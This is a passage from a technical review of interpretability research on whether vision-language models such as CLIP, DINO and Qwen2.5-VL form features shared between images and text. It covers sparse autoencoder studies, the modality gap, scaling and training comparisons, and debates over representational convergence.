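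Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared latents carry all the alignment between images and text, and that single-modality latents fully explain the modality gap. Their best evidence is the removal experiment, in which deleting the single-modality latents nearly merged the image and text embeddings but hardly changed retrieval in five of the six models. In the example with cats and dogs, this corresponds to deleting the third coordinate, which makes each photograph coincide with its caption and leaves the ranking of captions unchanged. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that earlier attempts to close the gap, by shifting the two groups of embeddings towards each other or deleting a few coordinates, had often made the models perform worse.

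The latents' meanings also fit this account. The shared ones represented colours, objects and actions, while the single-modality ones often responded to badly cropped images or patterns of names in text. A few very strong single-modality latents acted almost as constants.

The alignment ratios support a weaker conclusion. They rose more than tenfold only in CLIP ViT-B/32 and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other models, although the paper describes a more than tenfold rise across the models. In SigLIP2, where the ratio is 1.48, single-modality latents account for about 40% of the measured alignment.

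Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, also blame the training objective. They use a different penalty, the sum of $\sqrt{(z_i^{\,\mathrm{img}})^2 + (z_i^{\,\mathrm{txt}})^2}$ over all latents. If an image and its caption each activate a separate latent at strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, but if both activate the same latent at that strength, it is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing a latent lowers the penalty.

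They also proved that if a completely split dictionary can represent a set of matching pairs exactly, another dictionary can represent them with some overlap between each image and its caption, using at most one more active latent per input. However, the second dictionary may need an extra direction for every pair. The theorem shows that sharing is possible in principle, but such a dictionary would reveal little about which concepts the model shares.

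### The argument for two directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question an assumption behind both penalties, that a concept has the same direction in images and text. They trained one dictionary on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, so that neither had to fit both. To find latents for the same concept, they ran matching images and captions through the dictionaries and correlated each image latent's activations with each text latent's. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the matched latents' directions.

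Two paired latents from CLIP both responded to baseball. Their activations had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were about 55 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.42. For a pair that responded to police officers, the distance was 0.50. The team found the same pattern in CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. More strongly correlated latents tended to have more similar directions, but even for correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances were centred clearly above zero.

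If the directions differ, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input should learn two latents. For example, if the baseball directions are (0.889, 0.459) for images and (0.889, −0.459) for text, both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.790 − 0.211, or about 0.58. The best single direction is midway between them, at (1, 0). It reconstructs both vectors as (0.889, 0), leaving a squared error of 0.459², or 0.21, on each, while two latents leave no error. In general, if the cosine is $\rho$, the best single direction leaves a squared error of $(1-\rho)/2$ per vector.

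Sparsity does not push the autoencoder to merge a concept's text and image latents, because each input activates one latent either way. A second latent only takes up another place in the dictionary. Lee and colleagues proved that when inputs are very sparse and the dictionary has room for every direction, keeping all the directions separate gives the lowest error. A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept. The number of shared latents therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

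In the same calculation, merging the two baseball latents adds 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 to the reconstruction error. Under Lee and colleagues' simplified version of the equal-energy penalty, merging also subtracts 0.889², or 0.79, times the penalty's weight from the loss. Merging therefore lowers the total loss once the weight exceeds 0.42 / 0.79, or about 0.53, even though the model still has two directions.

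### Whether the penalty reveals sharing or imposes it

The two groups' synthetic tests appear to conflict. Dhimoïla and colleagues found the penalty harmless when the directions differed. Lee and colleagues found that, at a distance of 0.5, increasing the penalty's weight improved the agreement between image and text latents but made the learned directions less accurate. The threshold can explain both results, because the penalty merges distinct directions only above it. The 0.53 figure is not directly comparable with Dhimoïla and colleagues' weight of 0.0001, because the simplified version has only one concept and may scale the terms differently.

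Their results for identical directions are harder to reconcile. In that case, Dhimoïla and colleagues' ordinary dictionary did badly, with a matching accuracy of 0.29, while Lee and colleagues' ordinary shared dictionary did better than two separate ones. The most likely reason is the synthetic data. Dhimoïla and colleagues included features that occur in only one modality, whereas Lee and colleagues gave each image and its caption exactly the same concepts at the same strengths:

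$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i \qquad\qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

Here $x$ is the image embedding, $y$ is the text embedding, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the two directions for concept $i$. These equations include no single-modality features, so any gap between $x$ and $y$ has to come from differences between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$. Lee and colleagues' proof that a modality gap implies different directions therefore depends on the absence of single-modality features, an assumption the other side rejects.

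Neither group's assumption fits real captions very well. A photograph of a street usually contains sky, but its caption rarely mentions it. Lee and colleagues assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts, but here the caption lacks one. The other group assumes that a shared concept has equal energy in images and text, but the energy of "sky" would differ between them even if its direction were the same.

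Some of Dhimoïla and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty reveals existing structure. Even in the dictionaries trained without it, removing the single-modality latents lowered recall by less than 0.04 for five of the six models, so the shared latents were already nearly sufficient for retrieval. However, the team ran these tests on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which miss 11% to 26% of the variance in the embeddings, and the results do not show what the missing part contributes.

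Lee and colleagues' distances may have other causes too. Separately trained dictionaries can differ even when they learn from the same embeddings, and Papadimitriou and colleagues found a similarity of 0.16 in that case. Among the strongest latents the similarity was 0.92, a distance of only 0.08, so training noise alone is unlikely to explain a distance of 0.42 for a common concept, though it could for a rare one. The two baseball latents might also represent slightly different things. Photographs of baseball nearly always contain grass, while captions often mention players and bats, and each direction may include some of this content. A correlation of 0.67 is low enough to allow for such differences.

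### What forced sharing costs

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP ViT-B/32, using the same total number of parameters for each. Their method trains separate dictionaries for images and text, then gives each text latent the number of the image latent it correlates with. This leaves all the directions unchanged. The first three columns of results are for captioned photographs from MS-COCO, and the last is for ImageNet.

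| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | Right ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no penalty | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The group-sparse penalty raised the error by about 17% and gave the best classification. The equal-energy penalty barely raised the error but did not improve retrieval. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' study, explained variance fell by only 2.2 percentage points at most, partly because they chose the largest weight that kept the drop below five points.

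Separate dictionaries did best at retrieval once their latents were matched. Before matching, they scored almost zero because the latents were numbered arbitrarily. Their success shows that many image latents have a good counterpart in text, but the counterparts could still have the same directions, since matching would work just as well if they did. All four methods also do much worse than CLIP's own embeddings, which scored 56.72% on ImageNet in tests by Materzyńska and colleagues.

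A dictionary can also force images and text to use the same latents while allowing a different direction for each. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) did this for CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO, an image-only model. The autoencoder had a separate encoder and decoder for each model. For every photograph and its caption, the researchers added the three models' raw latent scores and kept the same top latents for all three. They also trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the other two models' embeddings from each model's latent activations.

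To test the result, they collected the labels of the 50 images that most activated each latent in each model and scored the labels' overlap from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80, compared with 0.26 when the top latents were selected separately for each model. The common selection reduced the variance explained from 73.2% to 66.3% for CLIP's images and from 87.4% to 72.5% for its text, but it improved the reconstruction of image embeddings from text activations from 23.4% to 51.3%.

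SPARC shows that a dictionary can give the same number to corresponding features in different embedding spaces. The latents for DINO and CLIP matched well even though the two models have separate spaces, and a direction in one has no meaning in the other. The high overlap is therefore not evidence that the three models share directions. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, used a similar design to connect DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna. They point out that latents with the same number do not necessarily have the same meaning, and they added a loss that trains each latent to respond similarly to an image and its caption. Because they trained the match, it cannot show how the original models represented the concepts.

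### Inside language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the final embeddings of models like CLIP, and Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether it applies to other architectures. Unlike CLIP, a language model that takes images as input uses the same layers for text and images, and has to produce the same word for a photograph of a dog as for a description of one. This should make shared features more likely.

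Liao and colleagues counted multimodal latents in Qwen2.5-VL. For each latent, one model described the image regions that activated it most, and another summarised those descriptions and the activating text. The multimodal rate is the share of interpretable latents with a clear meaning in both images and text. The consistency rate is the share of those latents whose two meanings the second model scored above zero for consistency. Multiplying the rates gives the share of all interpretable latents that pass both tests.

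| Layer | Multimodal rate | Consistency rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 29.4% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 32.2% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 30.8% | 20.2% |

Unlike in CLIP, most latents responded to both images and text, but about two-thirds of those had a different meaning in each. One latent can represent two unrelated things to save space in the dictionary, so a response to both modalities is weak evidence of a shared concept. The consistency rate did not rise steadily with depth, although other studies had found that image representations become more like text representations in later layers.

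Liao and colleagues mainly proposed a structured dictionary, which they trained to use the same latents throughout a coherent region of an image and different latents for different regions. The consistency rate rose at every layer, for example from 29.4% to 33.7% at layer 5. But the multimodal rate fell, from 77.0% to 48.2% at layer 10, so a smaller share of latents passed both tests at three of the four layers. Some mismatches remained, such as a latent that responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

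Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) found far fewer shared concepts with a stricter test. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, they examined the first 5,000 latents of a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, another image-reading language model. They classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, about 5% of the latents they could classify. They counted a latent as multimodal only if its visual and textual descriptions had a similarity above 0.8 according to both CLIP and a second model. A threshold of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal latents, and 0.9 would have given 23.

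Neither study measured whether the model uses one direction for both text and images or a separate direction for each. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that features can share a label but differ in direction or causal role. Dictionaries trained only on text do not show which is true either, because a text latent can respond to pictures even if the model's direction for pictures only partly overlaps with the latent's own. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to photographs is therefore compatible with either one shared direction or two separate ones.

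### How to decide between them

The missing control is a comparison within one modality. Researchers could split a set of images in half, train a dictionary on each half, match the latents and measure the cosine between their directions. They would then do the same for text. If the errors in the estimated directions are independent, the true cosine between the image and text directions is approximately

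$$\rho_{\mathrm{true}} \approx \frac{\rho_{\mathrm{image,text}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\mathrm{image,image}}\;\rho_{\mathrm{text,text}}}}$$

If the cosine is 0.58 between modalities and 0.92 within each, dividing the first by the second gives 0.63, and the concept has two distinct directions. If the cosine within each modality were only 0.60, the result would be 0.97, and the difference between the text and image directions would be almost entirely noise.

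This would not solve the problem of grass in the baseball photographs. To do that, researchers could edit one object out of each photograph and the matching word out of each caption, then estimate the directions from the changes in the embeddings. These estimates also would not depend on the dictionary's size or penalty.

Researchers could remove the direction estimated from text while a language model processes a picture, and compare the effect with removing the direction estimated from images. If there is one direction, both removals should impair the model's recognition of the object equally. If there are two with a cosine of 0.58, removing the text direction would leave 1 − 0.58², or 66%, of the squared length of the picture's component for that concept, and the model might still recognise the object.

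## How much depends on model size and how much on training

In dictionaries for CLIP, most latents responded to only one modality, but in a dictionary for Qwen2.5-VL, most responded to both. The two models differ in size, training data and training objective (the task the model is trained to do), and the dictionaries differ too. Any of these four differences could affect how many cross-modal features researchers found. To measure the effect of one, researchers have to hold the other three constant, which usually means training new models.

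### The same images, with and without captions

Karki and colleagues compared three image encoders with about one billion parameters each, trained on images from the same web collection. CLIP learned to match the images with their captions. DINO learned from images alone, by comparing altered versions of the same picture, and MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The encoders therefore differed in training objective and access to captions, but had roughly the same size and training images.

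The team collected photographs of 143 kinds of object and made images of the objects' names in various fonts and sizes. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to sort the photographs by object, then tested it on the images of words. They also did the reverse and averaged the two results. A classifier trained on photographs can sort the words correctly only if the layer represents both in a similar way.

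Because their tests had different numbers of possible answers, the team converted each accuracy $A$ into a share of the possible improvement over chance, $A_0$:

$$\frac{A - A_0}{100 - A_0}$$

An accuracy of 60% on a yes-or-no question gives 0.2. With 143 possible answers, where chance is 0.7%, the same accuracy gives 0.6.

In CLIP, classifiers trained and tested on photographs began to improve steeply about 40% of the way through the layers, and those trained and tested on written words at about 60%. Classifiers trained on one and tested on the other improved noticeably only after 90%. With DINO and MAE, classifiers also became good at sorting photographs and words separately, but transfer between the two stayed near chance at every layer. An encoder can thus recognise both horses and the written word "horse" without connecting them. Using 1,000 ImageNet categories gave similar results,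 as did comparing embeddings directly instead of training a classifier.

To check that CLIP was not simply matching roughly similar strings, the team paired 90 of the names with unrelated words that differed by one letter, such as "horse" with "house" and "goose" with "noose". For each photograph they calculated

$$\Delta = \cos(\text{photograph}, \text{"horse"}) - \cos(\text{photograph}, \text{"house"})$$

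where each word is a rendered image. In the early and middle layers of all three encoders, the two similarities were about equal. In CLIP's deepest layers both fell, but the similarity to the right word fell less, so a gap opened. DINO and MAE showed no such gap.

Another test used phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana", with matching pictures of fruit. CLIP's deepest layers scored above chance, most clearly for number and least for direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an encoder that recognised only the fruit and guessed the number would be right one time in four on the number test, well above the chance level of one in 80 for its 20 fruits and four quantities.

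Karki and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict properties of the rendered words. In CLIP, information about letters appeared early and information about grammar peaked in the middle layers. Information about meaning, such as whether a word names a fruit or a piece of furniture, became clear only about 90% of the way through the network, where transfer to photographs also began. So at this size, the training objective makes a large difference.

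### From 300 million to 7 billion parameters

The next comparison kept the DINO objective and varied model size. The models with 300 million and two billion parameters had also trained on the same two billion images. The larger one detected letters and word length better, but its transfer between words and photographs was hardly better. A model with seven billion parameters showed clear transfer in its deep layers, along with a preference for "horse" over "house".

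However, the largest model had also trained for longer. Karki and colleagues describe its training set as eight billion images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by the team that trained the model, describes a set of two billion images, each of which the model saw about four times, for a total of eight billion examples. The transfer could be due to the model's size, its longer training, or the two together.

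Fan and colleagues varied model size and amount of training separately, but used a different test. They measured how closely each DINO model matched the language model Llama 3.1 in which items it represented as similar in a set of captioned pictures. Increasing the size from one billion to seven billion parameters improved the match slightly. Training the largest model on four or eight billion examples instead of two billion improved it more. If the same is true of transfer, longer training contributed more than size. Running Karki's classifiers on the seven-billion-parameter model trained on only two billion examples would test this.

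Gjølbye and colleagues found that DINOv3-7B, an image-only model that also has seven billion parameters, links written words with related meanings. This is a second example of the ability in a large model trained without captions, but studying a single model cannot separate the effects of size and training either.

Size also appears to help only when the training images are varied enough. Fan and colleagues connected their encoders to a language model and tested the combined systems on 16 sets of questions about images. When DINO had trained only on ImageNet, increasing its size from one billion to three billion parameters did not improve its results. When it had trained on two billion web images, its average score kept rising up to seven billion parameters, while CLIP's largely levelled off after three billion. DINO's average exceeded CLIP's from five billion parameters onward.

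### Learning to read without captions

DINO's gains were especially large on questions that required reading text or charts, although it was trained without captions. Web images contain many signs, labels and diagrams, and Fan and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to read from these. They tested this by training two-billion-parameter DINO models on different selections of the same images. Each model was trained on two billion examples, so the DINO models differed only in the choice of images.

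| Encoder | Training images | All questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0% | 36.1% |
| DINO | All | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| DINO | The 50.3% that contain text | 53.4% | 33.2% |
| DINO | The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 53.7% | 40.4% |

The smallest selection has about 26 million images, so the model must have seen each one about 77 times. This selection was enough for DINO to overtake CLIP on text and charts.

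These scores measure how much useful information the encoder passes to the language model. That information can be just the shapes of the letters, since the language model can supply the meaning. Karki and colleagues tested the same filtered DINO models without a language model. Training on images rich in text made word recognition more stable in the deeper layers but improved transfer to photographs only modestly, leaving it far below that of CLIP and the seven-billion-parameter DINO. The training data largely made up for the lack of captions in reading, but not in connecting words with pictures.

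Captions still help models learn to read text when both training methods use the same, smaller set of images. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders with the same architecture on the same ten million images, with 20 passes over them. The encoders classified ImageNet photographs about equally well, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. When used in a system that answers questions about images, CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0% on questions about text, but the two were nearly equal on most other tasks. Captions may therefore make reading quicker to learn, while a large image-only model can catch up with enough suitable images.

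The captions also changed which images had similar representations in the encoder. Liu and colleagues looked for image pairs with a similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or style. CLIP was also better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%), which makes sense if captions often name the car model.

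The exact form of the caption training mattered less. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average score on questions from 41.4% to 40.8%, and replacing its text encoder with a large pretrained language model lowered it to 40.5%. This fits Goh and colleagues' earlier observation that a version of CLIP that predicted the words of captions developed features like those of the contrastive version.

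### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

One explanation for typographic attacks was that CLIP learned to match letters because some captions repeat the text in their images. How much this matters depends on how common such captions are. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned web images that many open versions of CLIP learned from. About 55% of the images contained text, and for 61% of these the caption repeated at least one of the words.

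LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to select these images, keeping only pairs whose image and caption were similar enough according to the model. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images that contained it, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas shaped like the text regions of other images lowered it only to 0.326. A CLIP-based filter therefore favours images that contain their captions as text, and later models trained on the filtered data learn even more from such pairs. CC12M, a dataset built without CLIP, had text in 37% of its images.

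The team changed only the training data and kept the architecture, objective and number of examples fixed. A small CLIP model trained on 12 million image-caption pairs classified 31.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly when the pairs were a random sample, 37.0% when the images had no visible text, and 12.9% when all of them did. Training only on images with visible text produced the strongest match between pictures of words and the same words as text.

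Captions that repeated the text in their images caused most of the damage to object recognition. In a smaller experiment, every training image contained text. A model trained on captions that repeated none of this text reached 13.2% on ImageNet, about the same as one trained on a random sample. A model trained on captions made up entirely of words from the image reached 1.3%.

Captions that repeat the words shown in an image could still contribute to a cross-modal feature when combined with ordinary captions. Training on the repeated words moves the embedding of the rendered word "spider" towards that of the text "spider", and training on ordinary captions moves the embeddings of spider photographs towards the same text embedding. The rendered word and the photographs may then end up close together, even though CLIP's loss never compares two images. DINO has no text embedding to connect them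 this way.

But this indirect link can be very weak. If two vectors each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as

$$2c^2 - 1$$

If a photograph and an image of a written word each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the same text, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. In Lin and colleagues' data, CLIP's similarities between images and captions were mostly around 0.3, which lowers the minimum to −0.82. CLIP can therefore match both images to the right text without placing them near each other.

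### Reading appears before meaning

In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) tracked two abilities during training. They used 3,000 captions, each with a picture of the scene and an image of the caption's words. An encoder that can read should match the image of the words to the right caption. One that also connects the words with what they describe should match that image to the right picture.

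The team trained a small CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on up to 1.28 billion image-caption pairs and tested it at 32 points along the way, so only the amount of training varied. ImageNet accuracy rose steadily from the start, but the ability to match rendered captions to text appeared abruptly after about 200 million examples. It appeared at about the same point in three runs of different planned lengths. Among 114 public models of various sizes and designs, the ability appeared at an ImageNet accuracy of around 40%.

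The change may look more abrupt than it is because the test gave credit only when the right caption ranked first. If that caption's rank among the 3,000 improves from 900 to 40 and then to 1, its score stays at 0 until the last step, when it becomes 1. Average rank could show more gradual progress.

The ability to match a rendered caption to its picture appeared later and improved slowly. After more than a billion examples, the small model succeeded in about 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for matching rendered captions to text. A larger encoder, ViT-L/16, trained with the same data, objective and number of examples, matched about 20% to the right picture. Because the training was the same, this is one of the cleaner results on size, but it compares only two models and measures whole captions rather than individual features.

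Differences in training may explain why size mattered more for CLIP than for DINO, where an increase from 300 million to two billion parameters did little for transfer. CLIP is trained to place both the written word and the photograph close to the same text, and a larger model may do this more accurately. DINO has to learn the connection from images in which words and things appear together, such as labelled products, so extra capacity may be of little use until the model has seen enough of these images.

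### Whether separately trained models converge

If a large enough image-only model can connect words with pictures, models trained on images and models trained on text may eventually represent the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that their representations are already converging. They reasoned that fewer representations suit a model that must perform more tasks, that a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and that neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

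Two separate models have no directions in common, so the team compared which items each model places close together. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair $i$, they found the $k$ nearest images according to a vision model and the $k$ nearest captions according to a language model, with $k$ set to 10. The score is the overlap between the two sets:

$$s_i = \frac{\left|\,\mathcal{N}_k^{\mathrm{img}}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^{\mathrm{txt}}(i)\,\right|}{k}$$

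Suppose one pair is a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption. If two of the ten photographs nearest to that photograph belong to the same pairs as two of the ten captions nearest to the caption, the pair scores 0.2. The overall score is the average over all pairs. Random neighbours would give about 0.01, and perfect agreement would give 1.

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with vision models, but the highest agreement score was only 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Their comparison also did not isolate the effect of model size, because the models came from different families with different training data.

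They supported the hypothesis with a mathematical argument about contrastive learning. Under certain assumptions, the best representation makes the similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

This measures how much more often $a$ occurs near $b$ than in general. If surfboards appear in 1% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with waves, the value is log 20, or about 3. If words occur together in the same proportions as the things they describe, a text model will learn the same value for "surfboard" and "waves".

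The proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, each containing all the information about it. Real captions do not meet this condition, since a description can't contain everything in a photograph of a solar eclipse. Some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are also hard to express in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and found that longer, more detailed captions increased agreement.

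### Objections to the evidence for convergence

Larger models can score higher on many similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. According to Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, one reason is width. Many measures add up the squared covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. For $n$ examples and unrelated models with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent coordinates of variance 1, the expected total is

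$$\frac{d_x\, d_y}{n-1}$$

which is not zero and grows with the models' width. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and two with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set scores typical of shuffled data to zero. After this correction, the convergence that earlier studies had found with measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The models' nearest neighbours still overlapped significantly, though the distances to those neighbours did not match.

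Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car might include any other vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that both processed images, or both processed text, kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collection grew, so larger collections do not lower every score this much.

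Agreement between images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection to always include the nearest 1%. The models therefore agree about broad categories but not about finer distinctions within them. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. In a test comparing the full ordering of similarities, agreement between images and text was just 51 to 58% of that between two vision models.

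Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Among models that scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning than those in the 2024 study, agreement with vision models levelled off. The earlier trend partly continued when the researchers used two older measures of language ability instead.

The quality of the captions may explain some of this. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on several collections and correlated their agreement with a vision model with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after the team shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so informative content seems to matter more than length. Agreement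 with vision models did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematics problems.

With good captions, separate image and text models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's image and text encoders. Models of the same modality reached about 0.5. Unlike CLIP, separate models still need an adapter to match a picture with its caption, because their vectors are in different spaces. The study again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so the objection that the agreement is coarse still applies.

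Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) object more strongly in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, reporting that no linear map can align existing image and text representations. They attribute this to the data itself, so they expect it to persist at any model size. They also found that image-reading models built on better-aligned components had fewer failures. The linear adapter let GPT-J describe photographs despite the misalignment they report, perhaps because a useful caption needs only the broad agreement that all these studies found.

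The convergence results are at best indirect evidence of cross-modal features. Rotating all of a model's vectors would not change which of them are neighbours, so a high score does not show that any particular direction in one model has a counterpart in the other. The coarse agreement does suggest that separately trained models are more likely to have matching features for broad categories, such as cars, than for details such as a car's pose or model.

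### What a language model learns about images from text

GPT-J developed its neurons for horses and other objects from text alone, so the choice of training text could affect which concepts an adapter can use. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) examines this by varying the text that language models train on before they receive any images. It distinguishes perception, such as recognising what is in a picture, from reasoning about the picture.

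Visual reasoning ability came mainly from training on code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept growing as their share of the training data increased. Text that describes the visual world was also crucial, but its benefit levelled off quickly, so a modest amount may be enough to prepare a model for images. These results cover only how well models perform visual tasks, so they do not show whether the models had more units that responded to both text and images.

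### Comparing features across model sizes

Studies of the features themselves give much less controlled evidence about size. Goh and colleagues found a Trump neuron in every CLIP model they examined, and Tarng and colleagues found features for drawn faces in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such features are evidently not limited to the largest models, but neither study measured whether larger models have more of them. The Claude models also belong to different generations, so their training differed as well as their size.

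Vulnerability to typographic attacks does not steadily rise or fall with model size either. On one set of images with misleading words, the words caused errors in the largest of five CLIP models about as often as in the smallest, and less often than in the three in between. A higher error rate could also mean that a model reads text better, rather than that it has more multimodal concept features.

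Dhimoïla and colleagues designed their dictionaries for a different purpose, but the dictionaries allow a more direct comparison of model sizes. With ordinary dictionaries, the alignment ratio was almost five times as high for CLIP ViT-L/14 as for the smaller ViT-B/32, which suggests that the larger model shares more between text and images. With the equal-energy penalty, the difference disappeared, so a researcher using only one of these methods could reach the wrong conclusion about size.

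Dictionary size can also mislead, because rarer concepts get their own latents only in larger dictionaries. Suppose a small model has cross-modal features for 1,000 concepts, and a large model has features for the same 1,000 plus 9,000 rarer ones. If each model's dictionary has room for only the 1,000 most common concepts, a researcher will count the same number in both. With much larger dictionaries, the small model's count would stay at 1,000 while the large model's rose toward 10,000.

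A controlled study would train models of several sizes on the same images and text, with the same objective, and search each for multimodal features using dictionaries of several sizes. It would use the same test concepts for every model and require each feature to respond to a concept in both modalities but not to near misses, such as "house" for "horse". To separate the effect of model size from that of training length, it would count these features at several points during each model's training.
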